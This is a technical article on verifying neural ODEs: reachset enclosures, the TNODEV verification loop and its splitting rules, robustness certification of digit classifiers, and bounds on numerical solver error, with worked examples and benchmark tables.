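The states that satisfy a linear inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Within a box, the left-hand side is smallest where x_lead is lowest and x_rear and v_rear are highest. In TNODEV's initial set, these values are 90 m, 11 m and 31 m/s, so the left-hand side is initially at least 35.6.

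Checking a property of the final state requires only a reachset enclosure, but checking that a system avoids an obstacle throughout requires a reachtube. The cruise controller's property also requires a tube, because a car that came too close after two seconds might have dropped back by the fifth. Sayed and colleagues say that the gap between the cars is evaluated over all five seconds, although TNODEV's specifications formally cover only the final state.

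### Checking a class label

A network is robust at a given image if the correct label keeps the highest score when each pixel changes by at most ε. For each wrong label, the outputs where it ties with or beats the correct one form a half-space, and the enclosure must avoid all of these half-spaces.

If the enclosure is a box, the lowest possible score of the correct label must exceed the highest possible score of every other label. This test can fail unnecessarily, because scores may rise and fall together. Suppose the correct label's score is s + 1 and another label's is s, where s lies between 0 and 3. The correct label always leads by 1, but the test fails because the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3] overlap.

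*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by bounding the difference between the two scores directly. A star set also preserves the relation between scores, so a verifier can find the smallest difference by solving a linear optimisation problem.

### Layers before and after the ODE

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE as any sequence of layers that includes at least one ODE block. They enclose the outputs of each layer in turn and use that enclosure as the input set for the next layer. Each enclosure contains every possible output of its layer, so the last one contains every possible output of the whole model.

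In their convolutional digit classifiers, two layers that detect local patterns turn the image into a long list of numbers. An ODE block transforms this list, and a linear layer computes the ten scores. A final softmax step converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order, so a verifier can ignore this step.

A controller and the system it controls fit the same definition. The cruise controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so five seconds of driving correspond to 50 copies of the controller alternating with 50 ODE blocks. Any looseness in one enclosure carries over to the next.

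For a nonlinear ODE block, NNV users have to choose settings for CORA. NNV's tutorial *Neural ODEs* lists the time step and the maximum number of zonotope generators among them. A failed proof may therefore result from the settings rather than the model.

### The verification loop

TNODEV works through the following steps:

1. Simulate trajectories from the corners, the centre and some random points of the initial set. If one violates the property, return "falsified" along with that trajectory.
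2. Otherwise, put the whole initial set in a queue as a single cell.
3. Take a cell from the queue, enclose its reachset and check the property. If the check succeeds, the cell is safe.
4. If the check fails, cut the cell in half along one coordinate and put both halves in the queue.
5. Return "safe" when the queue is empty, or "unknown" if the tool reaches its limit on iterations or time first.

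The cells together cover the initial set, so the property holds for every trajectory once all the cells have passed. Each split replaces one cell with two. A proof that ends with N cells therefore takes N − 1 splits and 2N − 1 enclosures, plus any enclosures that the splitting rule requires.

An "unknown" verdict can mean either that the property holds but the enclosures are still too loose to prove it, or that the property is false and the simulations missed the violation. In the vehicle example, 100 simulations missed the narrow band of starting points that lead to a collision. No cell containing part of that band can pass a sound check, so the loop would keep splitting there until it reached its limit. TNODEV searches for counterexamples only once, before the loop starts. Running more simulations from the cells that keep failing would concentrate the search where a violation is still possible.

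A more precise method can settle fewer cases if it is too slow. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3 on 20 instances of a property for ordinary neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. With exact star sets, it proved 8 instances, found violations in 3 and ran out of time on 9, taking 58 seconds on average. With approximate star sets, it proved 10, found violations in 3 and returned "unknown" for 7, taking 0.69 seconds on average.

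### Choosing where to split

TNODEV offers three rules for choosing the coordinate to split. The naive rule cuts the cell's widest side. The sensitivity rule, which Sayed and colleagues call MSIR, also considers how strongly each coordinate affects the velocity. It calculates

sᵢ = rᵢ · max |J_ki|, with the maximum taken over all rows k and all states in the cell,

where rᵢ is half the cell's width along coordinate i and J is the Jacobian of f. It then splits the coordinate with the largest sᵢ. The gradient rule, ING, shifts the cell slightly along each coordinate, computes a new enclosure each time, and splits the coordinate whose shift changes the enclosure's total width most. In n dimensions, this takes n extra enclosures per split.

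A small linear system shows how much the choice can matter. Let

ẋ₁ = −4x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁/4,

with the initial set [−0.02, 0.02] × [−0.01, 0.01] and the safe box [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.2, 0.2]. The trajectories follow ellipses around the origin, and by time π each has completed half a turn, which takes x to −x. The reachset is then identical to the initial set and lies well inside the safe box.

TNODEV's default method, mixed monotonicity, gives a much larger box because of the wrapping effect. If a cell has half-widths r₁ and r₂, its enclosure at time π has half-widths

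11.6r₁ + 46.2r₂ and 2.9r₁ + 11.6r₂.

For the whole initial set, these are 0.69 and 0.17. The first exceeds 0.5, so the check is inconclusive.

The naive rule splits x₁, because 0.02 is more than 0.01. Each half then has an enclosure with a half-width of 0.58 in x₁, which is still too wide. The sensitivity rule gives x₁ a score of 0.02 × 1/4 = 0.005 and x₂ a score of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so it splits x₂. The enclosures of the two halves have half-widths of 0.46 and 0.12, and their centres are 0.005 from the origin. Both enclosures fit inside the safe box, so the proof is complete after three enclosures, compared with at least seven under the naive rule.

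The gradient rule is uninformative here because the enclosure's width depends on the cell's size but not its position. Shifting the cell doesn't change the width, so every score is zero. The same is true of any linear ODE with this method. More generally, the rule measures the effect of moving a cell, but splitting a cell makes it smaller.

### Results in 2 to 12 dimensions

Sayed and colleagues ran the three rules on six benchmarks, with a limit of 5,000 iterations or two hours. The table gives the number of iterations and the total time:

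| Benchmark | Dimensions | Naive | Sensitivity (MSIR) | Gradient (ING) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31; 6.8 s | 29; 6.5 s | unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5; 15.6 s | 3; 10.8 s | 11; 47.0 s |
| Fixed point | 5 | 17; 53.8 s | 9; 34.5 s | 3; 53.8 s |
| Cart and pole | 12 | 2,037; 164 s | 63; 56 s | unknown |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15; 4.8 min | 7; 2.7 min | unknown |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 41; 20.0 min | 37; 29.6 min | unknown |

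Fourteen of the 18 runs proved the property, and the other four all used the gradient rule. Sayed and colleagues suggest that this rule's local estimates kept leading it to poor splits on the linear spiral. A more specific explanation is that a cell's position in a linear system doesn't affect the width of its enclosure.

On the cart and pole, the sensitivity rule reduced iterations by a factor of 32 but time by a factor of only 2.9. TNODEV processes cells in parallel, and a search with few cells may leave some processors idle.

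Every benchmark was safe, so the results do not show how well the initial simulations find rare violations. Sayed and colleagues chose the spiral's safe box themselves, and they widened the cruise controller's initial set because a single enclosure was enough to verify the original one.

Splitting the initial set is inefficient if most of the looseness arises later. For systems with neural controllers, *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents an algorithm that can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. If the pieces overlap, the algorithm processes some states more than once.

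### Image classifiers

In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested six digit classifiers on 50 random images each, using their tool NNVODE. Three had only fully connected layers around the ODE block, and three had convolutional layers. When every pixel could vary by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, NNVODE proved between 96% and 98% of the images robust for the fully connected models, in about half a second or less per image. For the convolutional models it proved between 86% and 100%, but verifying the largest model took 29 minutes per image. In another test, where only 80 pixels could vary, by up to 25.5, NNVODE proved at least 78% of the images robust for every model.

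All six models had linear ODE blocks, and star sets pass through linear blocks exactly. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work on classifiers with nonlinear ODEs.

Sayed and colleagues used two of the convolutional models to compare TNODEV with NNV 2.0, the successor to NNVODE. TNODEV cannot process ordinary layers, so NNV 2.0 handled those in both cases, and the tools differed only in the ODE block. TNODEV had to convert a star set to a box before this block. Its precise mode used linear optimisation to find the smallest box, while its fast mode ignored some of the star set's constraints. These are the results for 50 images with ε = 0.5/255, or half a grey level:

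| ODE state | Method | Proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 dimensions | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.8 s |
| 676 dimensions | TNODEV, precise | 29 | 23.0 s |
| 676 dimensions | TNODEV, fast | 29 | 2.2 s |
| 1,690 dimensions | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 s |
| 1,690 dimensions | TNODEV, precise | 30 | 35.9 s |
| 1,690 dimensions | TNODEV, fast | 30 | 0.83 s |

On the larger model, TNODEV's fast mode was 200 times faster than NNV 2.0 but proved 20 fewer images robust. The precise mode proved no more than the fast one, so the main loss of precision occurs inside the ODE block, not in the box at its input.

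(At one full grey level, Sayed and colleagues credit NNV 2.0 with 49 images on the smaller model, citing the 2022 paper. The table in that paper gives 96%, which is 48.)

A linear ODE block computes Mx + c for some matrix M and vector c. TNODEV finds the smallest box around the result exactly, but a box cannot record how the coordinates depend on each other. Suppose the block turns two inputs d₁ and d₂, each between −1 and 1, into

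u = d₁ − d₂ and v = d₁ + d₂.

Both u and v range from −2 to 2. If the correct label's lead over another label is 3 + u + v, it equals 3 + 2d₁ and is always at least 1. But the box around u and v also contains the point (−2, −2), where the lead would be −1. No input produces this point, since u = −2 requires d₂ = 1 and v = −2 requires d₂ = −1. A star set keeps the formulas for u and v in terms of d₁ and d₂, so it gives the correct minimum of 1.

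Neither tool split the initial set in this comparison. Splitting is less promising for images, because halving the range of each of the 784 pixels once would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Mixed monotonicity did even worse than the exact box. It proved no images robust when every pixel could vary, and took about 26 minutes per image when only one pixel could.

Training can make a classifier much easier to verify. Zeqiri and colleagues used neural ODEs whose numerical solver chooses from a limited set of step sizes, and they enclosed the solver's outputs instead of the exact flow. Each pixel could vary by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 50 times as much as in the comparison above. After adversarial training, the model classified 95.4% of the test images correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove any of them robust. Training that penalised loose enclosures raised the verified share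 to 89.0%, with 91.5% classified correctly under attack. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.5%, compared with 99.2% after adversarial training.

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) verifies class labels without computing a reachset. The state of its neural ODE consists of the class scores, and the image influences the vector field. The method checks the velocity on the border of the region where the correct label leads. If the velocity points back into the region everywhere on this border, no trajectory that starts inside can leave. For example, if the lead grows at a rate of at least 0.5 on the border, and changing the image by a distance of 1 alters this rate by at most 4, the label is safe for image changes of up to 0.125.

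The method verified 95.75% of handwritten digits for changes with a Euclidean length of 0.1, and 42.27% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 for a length of 0.141. Zeqiri and colleagues allowed much larger changes, since altering all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a Euclidean length of 2.8.

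## The exact solution and the trajectory a solver computes

An enclosure of the reachtube contains the exact solutions of ẋ = f(x), but a computer runs a neural ODE with a numerical solver, which approximates those solutions. A safety proof for the exact flow therefore applies to the running model only when combined with a bound on the solver's error. Some verifiers have a similar problem because they compute their enclosures with ordinary solvers.

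### A safe flow with an unsafe computation

Let ẋ = −15x with x(0) = 1. The exact solution is e^(−15t), which stays between 0 and 1. Euler's method with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the state by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at each step, so it computes 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. If states with x ≤ −0.4 are unsafe, a verifier can prove that the exact flow is safe, but the model run with this solver enters the unsafe set after one step.

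The error can also hide a violation. The exact state at time 0.1 is about 0.22, so if the unsafe set were [0.2, 0.25], the exact flow would be in it at that time but the computed trajectory would not.

A smaller step or a better method reduces the error. Ten Euler steps of 0.01 give 0.197 at time 0.1, and a single step of the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method gives 0.27. *Hypersolvers* (2020) explains that the error of a solver of order p is proportional to h^(p+1) in one step of length h and to h^p over the whole horizon. Once the steps are small enough, halving them therefore halves the whole-horizon error of Euler's method, which has order 1, and divides the fourth-order method's error by about 16.

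### Adding the solver's error to the enclosure

If every computed state is within ε of the exact state at the same time, an enclosure of the exact states enlarged by ε in every direction also contains the computed states. If the enlarged enclosure avoids the unsafe set, the running model is safe at every solver step.

For Euler's method, ε follows from comparing one exact step with one computed step. Let e_k be the distance between the exact and computed states after k steps, L a Lipschitz constant of f, and M a bound on ‖x″‖ along the exact solution. Even from the correct state, one Euler step can miss by h²M/2. The solver also evaluates f at a state that is already off by e_k, which changes the velocity by at most Le_k. Together,

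e_(k+1) ≤ (1 + hL) e_k + h²M/2.

Starting from e₀ = 0 and repeating this up to time T gives

ε = (hM / 2L) (e^(LT) − 1).

The exponential is the same as in the Grönwall bound because an early error puts the computation on a neighbouring trajectory, which can move away from the original for the rest of the horizon. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) compares residual networks with neural ODEs using an error bound for Euler's method that holds uniformly over all inputs.

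For ẋ = −15x with x(0) = 1, L is 15 and M is 225. With steps of 0.01, the formula gives ε = 0.26 at time 0.1, about ten times the true error. At time 1 it gives about 245,000, although the exact and computed states are both below 0.000001.

The formula is loose because it ignores the direction of the velocity. In this example, an Euler step of 0.01 multiplies existing errors by 0.85, but the formula uses 1.15. With the correct factor, the error never exceeds 0.01125/(1 − 0.85) = 0.075, however long the horizon, and the largest true error is about 0.03. Enlarging the exact reachtube by 0.075 gives [−0.075, 1.075], which proves that the computed trajectory never reaches x ≤ −0.4.

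If L is only a local constant, it has to hold wherever the computed states lie, which may be outside the original enclosure. Each step also adds rounding error, so very small steps can increase the total error again.

Many neural ODEs use an adaptive solver, which chooses step sizes to meet a tolerance. The solver computes each step with two methods of different order and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. Chen and colleagues write that such solvers can "approximately ensure" an output within the tolerance. The tolerance can't replace ε because it limits the estimated error of each step, not the true error at the end.

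### Validated and ordinary integration

A validated solver computes a set that provably contains the exact solution. CAPD and LRT-NG do this by using interval methods to bound truncation and rounding errors. *Towards a Set-Based IVP Solver for ODEs on the GPU* (Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) applies the same approach to the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method.

The truncation error of this method has nine terms, which involve derivatives of f up to fourth order and are easy to get wrong. The signs appear to be reversed in the formula printed by Auer and colleagues. For ẋ = x with a positive starting state, the method slightly underestimates the solution, but the printed correction would lower the result further, so the enclosure would miss the exact state. This may be only a misprint, but a guarantee also depends on the formulas and code being correct.

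Sayed and colleagues call TNODEV sound, although its mixed monotonicity method solves the doubled system with an ordinary solver. Auer and colleagues call such simulations in standard floating-point arithmetic "not fully verified".

In an extreme case, solver error can make the computed interval miss the reachset completely. For ẋ = −15x with starting states in [0.9, 1.1], one Euler step of 0.1 takes the end points to −0.45 and −0.55, so the lower starting state gives the higher result. The exact reachset is about [0.20, 0.25]. A good solver would be far more accurate, but its error could still matter when the margin is small. A validated solver would account for this error, and it might not loosen the bounds much, since the doubled system starts from a single point and has no initial spread to propagate.

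For the linear ODE blocks in image classifiers, TNODEV computes a matrix exponential instead of taking time steps. Sayed and colleagues prove that the resulting box is sound, but their proof assumes the exponential is exact, and computing it also introduces rounding error.

They also describe a "falsified" verdict as conclusive because it comes with a counterexample. That counterexample is a trajectory computed by a solver, so it proves that the exact flow is unsafe only if the final state lies inside the unsafe set by more than the solver's error.

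GoTube uses ordinary simulations to compute both its sampled trajectories and its stretching factors. If each simulated state is within η of the exact one, the distance between two of them can be wrong by up to 2η. GoTube's confidence level accounts for the choice of samples but not for this error, so "guaranteed with 99% probability" assumes that the simulations are exact. TNODEV's claim to be "sound" likewise assumes an exact solver. Both assumptions may be nearly true, but neither tool checks them.

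### A bound between a neural ODE and a residual network

A residual network with one block maps an input u to u + f(u), which is one Euler step of length 1 for the neural ODE ẋ = f(x). *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between this output and the neural ODE's state at time 1. This difference is the truncation error ½x″(t*) for some time t* between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, x″ = f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian of f, so the error is ½f′(x)f(x) evaluated at x(t*). Since t* is unknown, the method encloses the reachtube over [0, 1] and bounds this expression over the whole enclosure.

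With several coordinates, the formula does not hold exactly, because each coordinate may need a different t*. For the rotation ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ starting from (1, 0), the Euler step ends at (1, 1) and the exact solution at about (0.54, 0.84), so the error has length 0.486. But ½f′(x)f(x) equals −x/2, which has length 0.5 everywhere on the trajectory, so no single t* gives the error. A box around all possible values of the expression still contains the error because it bounds each coordinate separately. Sayed and colleagues use such a box in their example.

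For the five-dimensional network with a fixed point, CORA encloses the reachtube in a sequence of 20 zonotopes, and the method computes an error set for each one. In the box around these error sets, no coordinate of the error exceeds 0.064 in absolute value. An earlier bound, adapted to this setting, is that number multiplied by (e^L − 1)/L. This factor is about 10 for L = 3.62, so the earlier bound is 0.64.

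The factor accounts for errors that grow during later steps. It is unnecessary here because both models start from the same input and there is only one step. A solver with many steps would need such a factor, or a new enclosure at each step.

The error box lets a verdict on one model carry over to the other:

- To verify the neural ODE, enclose the residual network's outputs and add the error box.
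- To verify the residual network, enclose the neural ODE's reachset at time 1 and add the error box with its signs reversed. For example, an error between −0.02 and 0.06 becomes a correction between −0.06 and 0.02.

In the example, the first two coordinates had to end in [0.2, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.85]. Verification in each direction proved this for its own model. Some simulated outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the enclosure of the residual network's outputs, so the error box was necessary. The earlier bound was too large to prove the property, because adding 0.64 on both sides makes any enclosure at least 1.28 wide, and the safe interval for the first coordinate is 0.4 wide.

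Sayed and colleagues present the method as a way to verify one model without running a verification tool on it. This is true of the residual network but not of the neural ODE, because computing the error box already requires an enclosure of the neural ODE's reachtube. Verifying the neural ODE this way amounts to one long step of ordinary set propagation, an Euler step plus a bound on its truncation error. The method is more useful for verifying the residual network from the neural ODE, since it extends a proof about the exact flow to a discretised model.

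### Models that depend on their solver

The error bound treats the exact flow as the intended model and the solver's output as an approximation. After training with coarse steps, however, the solver's output may be the intended model, and the exact flow may differ greatly from it. Suppose the training data show a quantity that changes sign and halves every 0.1 seconds. With Euler steps of 0.1, f(x) = −15x fits the data perfectly, but the exact flow of this f never changes sign. No other one-dimensional ODE ẋ = g(x) has an exact flow that fits the data either, because its trajectories cannot overtake each other.

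*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of dependence in trained classifiers. Models were trained with different fixed step sizes and tested with other solvers. Those trained with coarse steps were accurate with the solver used in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply with a more precise one. Below a critical step size, switching to a more precise solver made no clear difference. With Euler's method, this threshold corresponded to between 9 and 16 network evaluations for handwritten digits, between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and more for two synthetic tasks.

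The coarse models' computed trajectories also crossed, which exact trajectories cannot do. Crossings can cause errors in methods that propagate only the boundary of the initial set. For ẋ = −15 tanh(x), an Euler step of 0.1 sends x to x − 1.5 tanh(x). The states −1.29 and 1.29 both go to about 0, while 0.66 goes to −0.21. A method that propagated only the end points of [−1.29, 1.29] would therefore compute a reachset of almost no width and miss −0.21. This cannot happen if the step size h times the Lipschitz constant L is less than 1, because an Euler step then changes the difference between two states by less than that difference, so the states cannot meet.

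Ott and colleagues proposed testing the model every 50 training iterations with a more precise solver and shortening the step if accuracy drops. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) reported the same dependence in models that predict trajectories, where a model trained with Euler's method had a small error only at step sizes near the one used in training. *Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) developed this into a convergence test, which runs a trained model with a range of step sizes and compares the errors on test data. Such tests cover only sampled inputs, so they can reveal a dependence on the solver but not prove its absence. They are still useful before verification, because if a model fails them, the proof must be about its solver's output rather than the exact flow.

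### Verifying the solver's output directly

A neural ODE run with a fixed step size is an ordinary neural network. Each Euler step is one copy of f whose output is multiplied by h and added to the state. Each fourth-order Runge–Kutta step uses four copies. Zeqiri and colleagues point out that tools for ordinary networks can verify this unrolled model. This removes the need to bound solver error, apart from rounding, but each step makes the network deeper.

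Adaptive solvers are harder to verify because their step sizes depend on the input. A set of inputs can lead to a continuous range of step sizes, and the range widens with each step. In 2023, Zeqiri and colleagues addressed this with a framework called GAINS, which changes the solver as well as the verifier. After each step, its solver can only keep the step size, multiply it by a fixed factor or divide it by that factor. With a factor of 2, the solver can keep a step size of ½, double it to 1, or, if the step fails, retry with ¼.

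GAINS bounds the solver's error estimate over all inputs in the set and follows every step size that the bounds allow. The number of possible step-size sequences grows exponentially with the horizon T, so GAINS merges those that reach the same time with the same step size. The number of steps to analyse then grows as T², up to logarithmic factors.

Zeqiri and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker can change the solver's steps. When each pixel of a handwritten digit could vary by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack changed the steps for 98.9% of images when the model had ordinary training and 73.4% when it was trained with GAINS. A verifier that assumes the same steps for all nearby images would therefore often analyse the wrong computation.

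The method also works for forecasts. On hospital records with 35 measured features, models predicted a patient's last measurement without data from the preceding 24 hours. A forecast counted as robust if small input changes could raise its error by at most about 10%. GAINS could not prove any forecast of an ordinarily trained model robust, but it proved 96.2% of forecasts robust for a model trained with GAINS. That training raised the average error only from 0.512 to 0.515. These proofs apply to models that run with the GAINS solver, not a standard adaptive one.

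Most later tools for neural ODEs still analyse the exact flow. Of the ten tools and techniques listed in the TNODEV paper's 2026 overview, only the bound for residual networks deals with a discretised model. The overview does not include GAINS.

Which model to verify depends on what the neural ODE represents. A classifier exists only as a computation, so its solver is part of the model. In the cruise control benchmark, the neural ODE describes the continuous motion of real cars. The cart and pole benchmark combines both cases, because the cart moves continuously while a computer would update the controller's internal state in steps. The benchmark treats all 12 coordinates as a single exact ODE, but a more faithful model would alternate solver steps for the controller with continuous motion of the cart.
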